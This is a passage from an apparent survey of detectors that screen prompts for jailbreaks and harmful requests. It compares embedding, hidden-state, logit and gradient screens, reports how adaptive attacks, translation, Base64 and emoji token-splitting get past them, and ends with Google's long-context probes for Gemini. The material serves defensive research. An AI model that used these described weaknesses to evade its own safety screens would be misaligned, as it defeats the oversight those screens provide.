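Different labels may be part of the reason. Xie and colleagues used a release called ToxicChat-1123, while Hu and colleagues don't name theirs. Toxicity is also hard to label consistently. In a trial by Lin and colleagues, annotators agreed on 96.1% of 720 prompts, but only 7.2% of the prompts were toxic, so the number of disputed prompts was more than half the number of toxic ones. *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025) evaluates a later gradient detector with the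 same release and metrics as GradSafe to keep the comparison fair.

Training data matters more. MULI learned from 5,082 ToxicChat prompts, while the basic GradSafe used four reference prompts from elsewhere. MULI's lead over GradSafe shrinks from 0.158 to 0.097 when both train on ToxicChat, and to 0.041 when neither does. That last gap is smaller than the disagreement over Llama Guard.

Hidden-state probes show a similar dependence on training data. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, built probes that combine the hidden states of all tokens within each layer, then combine the layers. The simplest version takes an average or a maximum. A second version learns a weight for each token and layer, and the largest uses multi-head attention, with 35 million trained parameters. The table gives AUPRC on ToxicChat.

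| Detector | Trained on ToxicChat | Trained on other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| MULI, Llama-2-7B | 0.913 | 0.796 (LMSYS-Chat-1M) |
| GradSafe, Llama-2-7B | 0.816 | 0.755 (four reference prompts) |
| Attention probe, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.898 | 0.798 (WildGuardMix) |
| Learned-weight probe, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.854 | 0.706 (WildGuardMix) |
| Simple pooling probe, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.812 | 0.565 (WildGuardMix) |

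Without training on ToxicChat, the best detector of each kind has an AUPRC between 0.755 and 0.798. However, these figures come from three papers, and Meyoyan and Del Corro kept only the human-labelled test prompts, which may change the share of toxic prompts and therefore the AUPRC.

Their results on WildGuardMix allow a more direct comparison of logits and hidden states, because every detector used Llama-3.2-3B and was trained on the same data. MULI, which uses logits, had an F1 of 83.8. Among the hidden-state probes, the simple pooling probe scored 82.8, the learned-weight probe 86.0, and the attention probe 88.6, almost the same as the 7-billion-parameter guard model WildGuard (88.9). Hidden states beat logits only when the probe could learn which tokens and layers to use.

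Text classifiers can also do well on ToxicChat. A separate T5 model with 780 million parameters, trained on that data set, has an AUPRC of 0.885. For unfamiliar prompts, the nearest comparison is with LEG, the fine-tuned encoder with 304 million parameters. After training on WildGuardMix, LEG had an F1 of 61.7 on ToxicChat, while the attention probe had 72.9. The probe's advantage may come from the larger language model it uses, and the two tests did not use exactly the same prompts.

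### Probes that learned the wrong patterns

An operator's traffic may differ from the training data much more than ToxicChat differs from WildGuardMix. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how well probes work despite such differences, using seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a simple classifier on the last token's final-layer hidden state, trained to separate one harmful data set from one harmless one with at most 500 prompts from each.

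Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two data sets. The researchers then tested probes on three unfamiliar sets. These probes had been trained on harmless Alpaca instructions and one of two harmful sets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions.

| Unfamiliar data set | Correct label | Accuracy | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Harmless | 79.2–95.2% | 4–21 |
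| AdvBench | Harmful | 0.4–43.4% | 56–99 |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 0–30.5% | 69–99 |

The paper's text gives the falls as 15 to 99 points, but some of the falls on Dolly are smaller. The probes labelled most unfamiliar prompts harmless, regardless of what the prompts asked for. Probes on larger models were not consistently better. When trained with BeaverTailsEval as the harmful set, probes caught 41.7% of AdvBench prompts on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 16.7% on the 70-billion-parameter version.

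Sentence form may explain part of this. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench prompts are mostly commands, as are many of the harmless instructions in Alpaca. A probe that had learned to associate questions with harm would miss AdvBench almost entirely.

Wang and colleagues looked for such surface patterns in several ways, starting with naive Bayes, which classifies a text by counting words or short word sequences. Its accuracy on familiar data was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. A high score on these data sets therefore requires no understanding of harm, though this result doesn't prove that the probes also relied on word counts.

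In the next test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions to change their structure, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly. Structure therefore had a strong effect on the score. Some replacements may have produced odd sentences, since GPT-4o's instructions suggested changing "bomb" to "book", but that can't easily explain why rewording helped so much.

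Vocabulary mattered too. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which include the question about killing a Python process.

Changing the layer or the type of classifier did not solve the problem. Probes on the first layer, where a model has done little to interpret the prompt, were still 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data. When the researchers asked three of the chat models whether prompts were safe, the models labelled at least 96.5% correctly on each of Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The models could therefore recognise the harmful requests, but the probes had not learned to use that ability.

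The experiment is a severe test, because each probe was trained on only two sources. It also measured accuracy at a fixed threshold. A probe can rank harmful prompts above harmless ones and still label nearly every prompt harmless if the threshold is too high for the new data.

### Leaving out one data set at a time

Fomin tested probes with much more varied training data, using 18 data sets with about 105,000 prompts in total. The usual method is to mix all the prompts and set some aside at random for testing. This inflates a detector's measured accuracy, because prompts from every source appear in both training and testing.

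If a collection includes Enron emails, all harmless, and AdvBench requests, all harmful, a detector could classify both sets perfectly by learning to recognize emails. It would then classify a malicious email from a new source as harmless, and testing on the random split would not have revealed the problem.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage. The developer trains the detector on all the data sets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each data set. Fomin merged two closely related sets, which left 17 rounds. The results are AUROC scores for linear probes.

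| Chat model | Random split | One data set left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Part of the fall may come from combining the scores of 17 separately trained probes in the right-hand column, since a score of 0.6 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across data sets, so an operator can't expect a threshold tuned on one source to suit another.

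Detection rates also varied widely around the averages. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests. When Fomin left both sets out of training at once, detection of such requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so training on each set had helped the probe recognise the other. On InjecAgent, which hides malicious instructions in the output of software tools, the probe caught 98.9% of attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

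More complex probes scored lower than the linear probe on Llama. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.841 for a small neural network and 0.838 for a probe on features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a hidden state as a long list of mostly zero values that are easier to interpret. On Gemma, however, the autoencoder features gave higher accuracy than the raw hidden states (76.2% compared with 68.3%). A single-layer prototype classifier similar to MLPM was 76.0% accurate on Llama, compared with 81.8% for the linear probe. The prototype classifier flagged fewer Enron emails but missed many more of the instructions hidden in emails and documents.

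Fomin also compared the Llama probe with other screens, each time setting the probe's threshold so that its false positive rate on harmless data sets matched the other screen's. The figures below are true positive rates.

| Screen and false positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Hidden instructions | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (0.4%) | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% |
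| Probe (0.4%) | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (3.0%) | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe (3.0%) | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, asked directly (4.4%) | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
| Probe (4.4%) | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

Prompt Guard 2 does better than the probe on hidden instructions at 0.4%, although the paper's introduction says that the probe leads all three other detectors there at matched rates. Llama Guard 3 is far better than the probe on harmful requests, its intended use, and the probe is better on the other three kinds of attack at 3.0%. The result for Llama-3.1-8B depends heavily on how the question is worded. In a separate test of four wordings, it caught between 11% and 93% of hidden instructions, and the wording that caught the most also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts.

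Two DeBERTa encoders fine-tuned to detect prompt injections failed in opposite ways. ProtectAI's model flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught only 8% of hidden instructions and no harmful requests. Deepset's model caught nearly every attack but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

The probes were hard to correct. A classifier could identify a prompt's source from the same hidden states with 89.1% accuracy, so Fomin tried removing the 16 directions that best identified the source. This lowered the probes' accuracy by 1.75 points, apparently because some of those directions also carry information about harm. Six other fixes, such as giving small data sets more weight, changed accuracy by −1.0 to +0.7 points.

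### Adding a classification request after the prompt

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, change the model's input instead of the classifier. They add a 29-token instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its response by stating whether the input is malicious or benign. The model never writes this response. A linear probe uses the hidden state at the instruction's last token, when the model should be preparing to classify the prompt.

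The added text doesn't affect the answer the user receives. A chat model stores intermediate results for the tokens it has processed, so the software can run the 29 extra tokens after the user's message without processing the message again. It then takes the hidden state and discards the extra tokens, and the model answers the original prompt.

David and Fomin used leave-one-dataset-out testing again, on 13 datasets. They ranked the harmful prompts in each of nine sets against one shared pool of harmless prompts. The table gives the average results over those nine sets.

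| Chat model | AUROC, no instruction | AUROC, with instruction | True positives at 1% false positives, no instruction | True positives at 1%, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.897 | 0.936 | 30.9% | 50.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.917 | 0.949 | 17.8% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.942 | 0.947 | 30.2% | 34.7% |

Assuming a random split would again give an AUROC of about 0.996 on Llama, the instruction recovers roughly two fifths of the loss. The improvement matters more at a strict threshold, where the Llama probe detects about half of the unfamiliar attacks instead of under a third. Results still vary widely, however, and Qwen's detection of the password-extraction prompts in Mosscap fell from 14.9% to 0.5%.

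Asking for a classification seems to matter more than naming the classes, at least for ranking. When David and Fomin replaced "malicious" and "benign" with the meaningless labels "A" and "B", Llama's AUROC rose by 3.6 points, nearly as much as the 3.8 points with the real labels. An irrelevant fact about the ocean had almost no effect on Llama. But at a 1% false positive rate, the meaningless labels lowered Llama's detection rate to 22.5%, so the real labels are the better choice for an operator.

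The instruction also helped probes that combine scores from many tokens, though the best wording varied with the type of probe. This result only partly addresses the concern in *False Sense of Security*. Because "A" and "B" worked, the gain in ranking doesn't depend on alarming words in the instruction, but the probe may still rely on surface patterns in the user's prompt. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself, and they did not test the instruction on long conversations or tool output.

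### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

A screen that raises few false alarms on ordinary prompts can still raise many on hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that contain alarming words or phrases. *JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025) used hard negatives to test five designs of embedding detector, most with about 400 million parameters, against existing screens.

Three of Datta and Rajasekar's test sets come from NotInject, and each has 113 harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. A fourth has 971 harmless prompts from WildGuard. The researchers also built JavelinBench, which has 1,108 attacks and 2,819 safe prompts. Many of the safe prompts are easy to mistake for attacks.

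| Screen | False positives, average of four harmless sets | False positives on JavelinBench | Attacks missed on JavelinBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raudra, their best design | 5.2% | 1.9% | 8.7% |
| Ashwina, boosted trees on embeddings | 5.2% | 2.7% | 27.8% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 6.5% | 0.4% | 30.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million | 7.5% | 1.0% | 46.7% |
| ProtectAI's DeBERTa detector | 38.3% | 6.6% | 19.0% |
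| Prompt Guard, first version | 98.1% | 49.8% | 8.7% |

ProtectAI's detector flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts in Fomin's collection and 38.3% here. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.4% and 7.5%, respectively. An operator who sets a threshold using ordinary questions could therefore get far more false alarms on prompts about security, fiction or computer processes.

Small differences in the table mean little, because a single prompt changes the rate on each NotInject set by 0.9 points, and the paper's average accuracies aren't always consistent with the false positive rates it reports. Datta and Rajasekar designed JavelinBench themselves, and their training data includes material from the project that produced NotInject, so these sets may favour their own detectors.

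Their ToxicChat results use a different definition of harm from those for MULI and GradSafe. They counted only the 204 jailbreaks as attacks and treated the other 9,961 prompts as safe, including toxic ones. Raudra missed 3.4% of the jailbreaks and flagged 1.1% of the other prompts. Ashwina flagged 1.0% of the other prompts but missed 46.6% of the jailbreaks, and a random forest on similar embeddings missed 47.5%. Those two had few false alarms largely because they flagged few prompts at all. Jailbreaks made up only 2% of the set, so even Raudra's rates imply that over a third of its flags were false alarms.

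Labels are a particular problem for hard negatives. One prompt in WildGuard's test data is a long request about translating a historical novel, and it tells the model to override all previous requests. The data set labels it a jailbreak, but Datta and Rajasekar consider it harmless. On the harmless prompts in another data set, ImprovedLLM, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 52.4%, GPT-4o flagged 53.0% and Raudra flagged 0.9%. Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-4o are very different screens, so their similar rates suggest that many of those prompts look like attacks under a broader definition.

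### Which families researchers have tested on unfamiliar prompts

Researchers have tested all four families on unfamiliar prompts, but with very different thoroughness.

| Family | Tests on unfamiliar prompts | Missing from these tests |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding detectors | LEG across three data sets; Prompt Guard 2 and two DeBERTa detectors on Fomin's collection | Leave-one-dataset-out training, including for frozen encoders such as Reflex-Guard's |
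| Hidden-state probes | Single new data sets; leave-one-dataset-out testing on several model families | The added instruction on long conversations and tool output |
| Logit detectors | MULI across three data sets; SelfGrader, which needs no training | Leave-one-dataset-out testing |
| Gradient detectors | GradSafe on ToxicChat, XSTest and whole conversations | Leave-one-dataset-out testing; GradSafe-Adapt outside ToxicChat |

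Probes have the worst published results partly because researchers have given them the hardest tests. MULI is closely related to a linear probe, and at strict thresholds it detected far fewer harmful prompts when it was trained on one data set and tested on another, so it would probably do poorly in leave-one-dataset-out testing too.

GradSafe uses only four reference prompts, so it has less opportunity to learn patterns specific to one data set. It still needs a threshold, which can fail on unfamiliar traffic. In the test by Sheta and colleagues, a threshold set on model-written conversations flagged more than 90% of the real conversations that they counted as harmless.

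## Detection of adversarially reworded prompts

Prompts from a new data set differ from a detector's training data by accident, but an attacker changes a harmful request on purpose, keeping its aim and altering its form until the detector no longer flags it.

### What each kind of rewording disturbs

The common kinds of rewording interfere with different signals, so a screen can resist one kind and miss another.

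| Rewording | What the attacker does | What it mainly disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless suffix | Adds apparent gibberish to a plain request | The chat model's refusal scores, though it raises perplexity |
| Role play | Puts the request inside a story or persona | Refusal scores and last-token hidden states; the average embedding of a long prompt |
| Translation | Uses a language with little safety training | Encoders and guard models trained mostly on English; refusal scores |
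| Encoding | Writes the request in a code such as Base64 | Text encoders, which can't decode it |
| Splitting a request | Breaks the request into harmless-looking pieces | Embeddings, and any detector that relies on harmful phrases |
| Several turns | Approaches the goal over a conversation | Any screen that reads one message at a time |

Test results can depend heavily on the language or encoding of the prompts. Hu, Chen and Ho protected Llama-2-7B with the guard model Llama Guard 2 and counted a prompt as stopped if either model refused it. The two models stopped 98.0% of harmful requests in German, Swedish, French or Chinese, but only 4.0% of those in Base64. The four languages are an easy test because all are common online. In a later test with Bengali, an earlier version of Llama Guard let through 95.2% of the prompts.

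### Pass rates by attack

Zhang and colleagues, who developed SelfGrader, compared it with other screens on six sets of attacks against Llama-3-8B. The sets contain 1,000 human-written jailbreaks, 100 prompts each from GCG, AutoDAN and DrAttack, 315 harmful requests in Bengali, and 600 prompts from ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack.

All figures in the table below are percentages. The last column gives the average false positive rate on four sets of harmless prompts: ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval), mathematics (GSM8K), programming tasks (HumanEval) and prompts that only sound harmful (OR-Bench). The guard models checked only the prompt.

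| Screen | Written by people | GCG | AutoDAN | DrAttack | Bengali | ActorAttack | Average pass rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfGrader | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 11.8 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Token Highlighter | 10.5 | 14.0 | 6.8 | 9.5 | 4.4 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 99.2 |
| Gradient Cuff | 7.1 | 14.3 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 16.1 | 0.3 | 7.7 | 25.2 |
| GuardReasoner | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 36.0 | 34.3 | 72.7 | 24.1 | 2.8 |
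| WildGuard | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50.0 | 80.6 | 96.2 | 39.0 | 1.5 |
| Prompt Guard | 0 | 8.0 | 42.0 | 94.0 | 100 | 0 | 40.7 | 0.9 |
| GradSafe | 61.0 | 78.0 | 5.0 | 42.0 | 91.8 | 99.3 | 62.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama Guard | 56.2 | 38.0 | 47.0 | 84.0 | 95.2 | 99.8 | 70.1 | 1.4 |
| Perplexity filter | 100 | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.7 | 0.2 |

WildGuard's miss rate depended heavily on the kind of attack. It missed no more than 3.3% of the human-written, GCG and AutoDAN prompts, but half of the DrAttack prompts and nearly all of the ActorAttack prompts. Reflex-Guard missed every DrAttack prompt at its default threshold, and Prompt Guard missed 94% of them. The average pass rate weights all six sets equally regardless of size, so one DrAttack prompt counts as much as ten human-written jailbreaks.

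SelfGrader had the lowest average pass rate and few false alarms. However, Zhang and colleagues were testing their own method, and the screens had very different false positive rates. GradSafe and Prompt Guard each flagged fewer than 1% of harmless prompts, so they would probably have caught more attacks at stricter settings.

Without a screen, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to only 10.0% of the attacks on average. GradSafe stopped 37% of the attacks but lowered their success rate only to 9.8%, so it must mostly have caught prompts that the model would have refused anyway. This makes sense because GradSafe depends on the model's refusal training. Gradient Cuff lowered the success rate to 2.4%, and SelfGrader to 0.1%.

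### False alarms on harmless prompts

Token Highlighter stopped 92.4% of the attacks but also 99.2% of the harmless prompts, so its low pass rate is not a sign of good detection.

Token Highlighter's false positive rate was also 99.2% with three other chat models, including Qwen3.5-9B, on which it stopped no attacks. This suggests an error in the implementation or the scoring, especially since the method's creators reported that models using it gave competitive answers to AlpacaEval questions.

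Gradient Cuff's results varied widely between chat models.

| Chat model | Gradient Cuff, average pass rate | Gradient Cuff, average false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.7% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 0% |

The last row probably reflects Gradient Cuff's failure to recognise refusals. Without a screen, Qwen3.5-9B gave harmful answers to only 0.1% of the attacks, so it presumably refused most of them. Gradient Cuff's first rule should then have rejected those prompts, but it misses refusals that don't contain its stock phrases.

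On Llama-3-8B, Gradient Cuff wrongly flagged 51.2% of the programming tasks but only 10.0% of the OR-Bench prompts, which were written to sound harmful, so alarming vocabulary doesn't seem to cause the false alarms. The programming tasks may be flagged more often because random noise makes a precise task hard to understand, and the model then apologises instead of answering.

Some of the guard models' false positive rates also look unreliable. WildGuard receives only the prompt here, so its rate should not depend on the chat model. But on OR-Bench it flagged 3.1% of prompts when the chat model was Llama-3-8B and 11.7% when it was either Qwen model.

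### A second comparison of the same attacks

In *SoK*, Wang and colleagues had already tested most of these screens on the same six kinds of attack and the same chat model. Averaging their results over those six attacks gives these pass rates:

| Screen | Zhang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff | 7.7% | 19.1% |
| GuardReasoner | 24.1% | 24.5% |
| WildGuard | 39.0% | 35.5% |
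| Prompt Guard | 40.7% | 57.3% |
| GradSafe | 62.9% | 60.2% |
| Llama Guard | 70.1% | 69.9% |
| Perplexity filter | 93.7% | 93.7% |

The two studies agree closely except on Gradient Cuff and Prompt Guard, and ActorAttack accounts for nearly all of the difference in both cases. In *SoK*, 64.8% of ActorAttack prompts passed Gradient Cuff and 99.5% passed Prompt Guard. The newer study reports pass rates of 0.3% and 0%, respectively.

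The older figure for Prompt Guard is more believable. Prompt Guard classifies text without using the chat model, and Zhang and colleagues state that it received the same ActorAttack prompts whichever model it protected, so its pass rate should have been the same for every model. But they report 0% with Llama-3-8B, 41.2% with Vicuna-13B, 97.6% with Qwen3.5-9B and 100% with Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the newer study's ActorAttack figures with those from *SoK* would raise its averages to about 57% for Prompt Guard and 18% for Gradient Cuff.

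*SoK* also found fewer false alarms for Gradient Cuff, which flagged 8.3% of AlpacaEval prompts, compared with 24.1% in the newer study. The 8.3% rate was still the highest of any screen in *SoK* on that set.

SelfDefend, which uses a language model to find harmful passages in the prompt, had the worst result on OR-Bench, flagging 22.1% of the benchmark's harmless prompts. WildGuard flagged more than 10% when given only the prompt and less than 5% when also given the answer, which, if harmless, can show that an alarming question was innocent.

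*SoK* repeated its tests with Vicuna-13B, which is much easier to jailbreak. Across nine attacks, the average success rate without a screen was 64.9%, compared with 23.7% for Llama-3-8B. The change of chat model affected the screens very differently:

| Screen | Pass rate with Llama-3-8B | Pass rate with Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 64.0% | 99.5% |
| Gradient Cuff | 26.9% | 57.2% |
| Llama Guard | 70.4% | 80.2% |
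| Prompt Guard | 59.7% | 59.6% |
| GuardReasoner | 28.0% | 27.4% |

Some attacks generate different prompts for each chat model, which may explain the change for Llama Guard. The changes for GradSafe and Gradient Cuff are much larger, which is consistent with these detectors' dependence on refusal training, and both detectors help least on the model that most needs protection.

SelfGrader has a similar weakness when the chat model is also the grader. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, 55.2% of the human-written jailbreaks got past the detector with Vicuna-13B as grader, compared with 1.3% with Llama-3-8B. Part of the difference may come from the coarser ten-point scale that Vicuna requires. An operator whose chat model is weakly trained could use a separate grader.

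### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack uses prompts prepared without regard to the detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises prompts after seeing the protected system's replies or designs them using knowledge of how the detector works. Detectors tend to do better against fixed attacks because nobody has searched for their weak points.

Hu, Chen and Ho tested Gradient Cuff against adaptive versions of three attacks. They measured the share of attack prompts that either Gradient Cuff or the chat model refused.

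| Attack | Llama-2-7B, fixed | Llama-2-7B, adaptive | Vicuna-7B, fixed | Vicuna-7B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 77.0% | 77.8% | 69.4% | 35.6% |
| TAP | 95.0% | 89.8% | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| GCG | 98.8% | 98.6% | 89.2% | 88.0% |

On Vicuna with Gradient Cuff, adaptive PAIR cut the refusal rate almost in half, while adaptive TAP and GCG barely changed it. Knowing more about the detector did not make an attack more effective, since adaptive GCG used the chat model's parameters and the details of Gradient Cuff, while PAIR used only the system's replies.

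The GCG attack weakened the signal. On Vicuna, it lowered the median length of the estimated gradient from 876 to 636, still well above the screen's threshold of 131. A longer or better search might have lowered the median further. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weaker evidence about a screen than a successful one, which proves that the screen has a weakness.

Zhang and colleagues tested SelfGrader on three attacks that revise their prompts after each reply: TAP; LLM-Fuzzer, which mutates jailbreak templates written by people; and X-Teaming, in which several cooperating models plan a conversation. *SoK* had used the same attacks. Each cell gives the pass rate on Llama-3-8B from Zhang and colleagues, then the rate from *SoK*.

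| Screen | TAP | LLM-Fuzzer | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfGrader | 20% / not tested | 5% / not tested | 0% / not tested |
| Gradient Cuff | 10% / 9% | 0% / 48% | 1% / 71% |
| GuardReasoner | 7% / 7% | 1% / 2% | 65% / 96% |
| Prompt Guard | 93% / 94% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 100% |
| Llama Guard | 46% / 46% | 56% / 68% | 81% / 100% |

SelfGrader let through 8.3% of adversarial prompts on average, compared with 3.7% for Gradient Cuff in the same study. Gradient Cuff also raised far more false alarms, so its lower rate doesn't show better detection. SelfGrader did worst against the TAP attack, letting through a fifth of the prompts, although only 6% led to a harmful answer.

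The X-Teaming results are hard to trust because the two studies' results differ so much. Both report that the attack succeeded 91% of the time without a screen. In *SoK*, it still succeeded 64% of the time against Gradient Cuff and at least 85% of the time against every other screen. It succeeded 95% or 96% of the time against three guard models that had access to the chat model's answers. The newer study reports a 0% success rate against SelfGrader, but it reports the same rate against Prompt Guard, which caught nothing in *SoK*. The studies may have presented the conversations to the screens differently.

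Two further tests targeted the grading itself. In one, an automated search looked for a suffix that would make each screen more likely to give its "allow" answer. SelfGrader's "allow" answer was the token "0", and none of the prompts passed.

However, the suffix test was weak. Adding a suffix lowered the pass rate for Llama Guard from 56.2% to 47.1%, so it made the attack less effective. For SelfGrader, "0" means harmless on one of its two scales and extremely dangerous on the other, so even a successful suffix could shift the two grades in ways that largely cancel out. The result doesn't show how SelfGrader would perform against an attack on its combined score.

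The other test inserted emoji into words to change how the model splits them into tokens. Llama Guard's average pass rate rose from 70.1% to 90.5%, while SelfGrader's fell slightly, from 2.5% to 2.2%. In the largest set, however, the share of human-written jailbreaks that passed SelfGrader rose from 1.3% to 9.1%.

Hidden-state detectors can fail completely under adaptive attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a middle-layer probe that blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack. The attack lowered scores by 66.4 points on average. The highest score among the attack prompts was −10.5, and the probe's threshold was −5.2, so a slightly lower threshold would not have helped.

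*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors against attackers who had full knowledge of them. At a 5% false positive rate, HiddenDetect, which compares hidden states with a refusal direction, caught almost no attacks, while the paper's own detector, MTK, still caught 85% of attacks on Vicuna-7B. Each detector faced a different attack, so part of the gap may reflect how well each attack worked.

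The 5% rate also came from the Dolly instructions, and Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK flags far more of real users' prompts when its thresholds are set on those instructions. With a threshold strict enough to avoid flagging so many real users' prompts, MTK might catch fewer adaptive attacks.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies, including the three broadest comparisons, tests embedding, hidden-state, logit and gradient detectors together against adaptive attacks at equal false positive rates.

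| Study | Embedding | Hidden-state | Logit | Gradient | Adaptive attacks | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (SelfGrader) | Prompt Guard | None | SelfGrader, perplexity | GradSafe, Gradient Cuff, Token Highlighter | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues (*SoK*) | Prompt Guard | None | Perplexity | GradSafe, Gradient Cuff | Yes | No |
| Tehabsim and colleagues | None | Linear probe, HiddenDetect, MTK | Perplexity | GradSafe | No | Yes |

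A detector can appear to resist attacks simply because it flags more prompts of every kind. A fair test would therefore set each detector's threshold to give the same false positive rate on the same sample of real harmless prompts. It would also attack each detector with a method designed for it, using the same amount of computation for each.

Tehabsim and colleagues tested twelve families of fixed attacks on four chat models, with thresholds set to target false positive rates of 1% and 5%. They found that the prompts in one suffix-based family all contained the same underlying request and differed mainly in the suffix, so a detector could do well by recognising that request. They therefore built a replacement with 850 different requests.

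Their experiments also show that adding known attacks to a detector's examples may not make the detector safer overall. MTK compares each prompt with a stored bank of harmless and harmful examples. When the researchers replaced some of the harmful examples to improve detection of one attack family, detection of other families sometimes fell.

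## Prompt screens in production systems

Google, Anthropic, Singapore's government technology agency and the delivery company DoorDash have described screens they built for live services. These screens use hidden-state probes, trained text classifiers and language models that judge prompts, often in a cascade. None of the four describes a logit or gradient detector. Anthropic uses the word "logits", but for its classifiers' output scores, not the chat model's next-token scores.

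### Screening Gemini for cyberattack requests

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a Google DeepMind team's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use hidden states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and check only the user's input. The task is difficult because attackers and security staff ask similar questions. A request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, for example, counts as harmless.

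The team trained its probes on 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. It trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on a separate validation set. The choice of design mattered much more than the starting point.

The team deliberately made the test sets different from the training data. For instance, the harmless training prompts came partly from one Google product, and the harmless test prompts came from another. The largest difference was length. The long harmless test prompts were mostly program code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit of about a million. The team made long attack prompts similarly, placing a harmful request before, after or among the code.

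### Why the first probes failed on long inputs

A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. A 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt makes up only 1/9,000 of the tokens averaged.

An attention probe, which gives some tokens more weight than others, still missed 87.9% of long attacks. Suppose it gives each of the 100 harmful tokens 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. In a 1,000-token prompt, the request gets 99% of the total weight. In a 900,000-token prompt, it gets 10%, because the ordinary tokens are so numerous. (The paper's text blames false alarms for the attention probe's trouble with long inputs, but its results show no false alarms on them.)

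The team's first remedy, MultiMax, replaces the average with a maximum. The probe has several sets of weights, called heads, and adds up the highest token score from each. Harmless text can't dilute a maximum, but a longer prompt has more tokens that could score high by chance. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and these errors are independent, the probe flags about 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts and 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts. One MultiMax probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82.1% of the long harmless prompts.

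The team selected a "rolling" probe that calculates a weighted average within every run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest result. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, although its training data contained no long inputs.

The team also tried AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. It tested about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at a form of MultiMax on its own. The resulting probe did nearly as well as the rolling probe on long inputs, though the search had used some long inputs to choose between designs.

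Training an attention probe directly on long inputs also worked, but it took 22 times the training resources. The hidden states of a million tokens are so large that the training software must keep moving them in and out of the processors' memory.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Weighted error |
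|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0% | 20.9% | 38.5% | 1.1% | 82.1% | 38.14% |
| Rolling probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 27.6% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
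| Attention probe, trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
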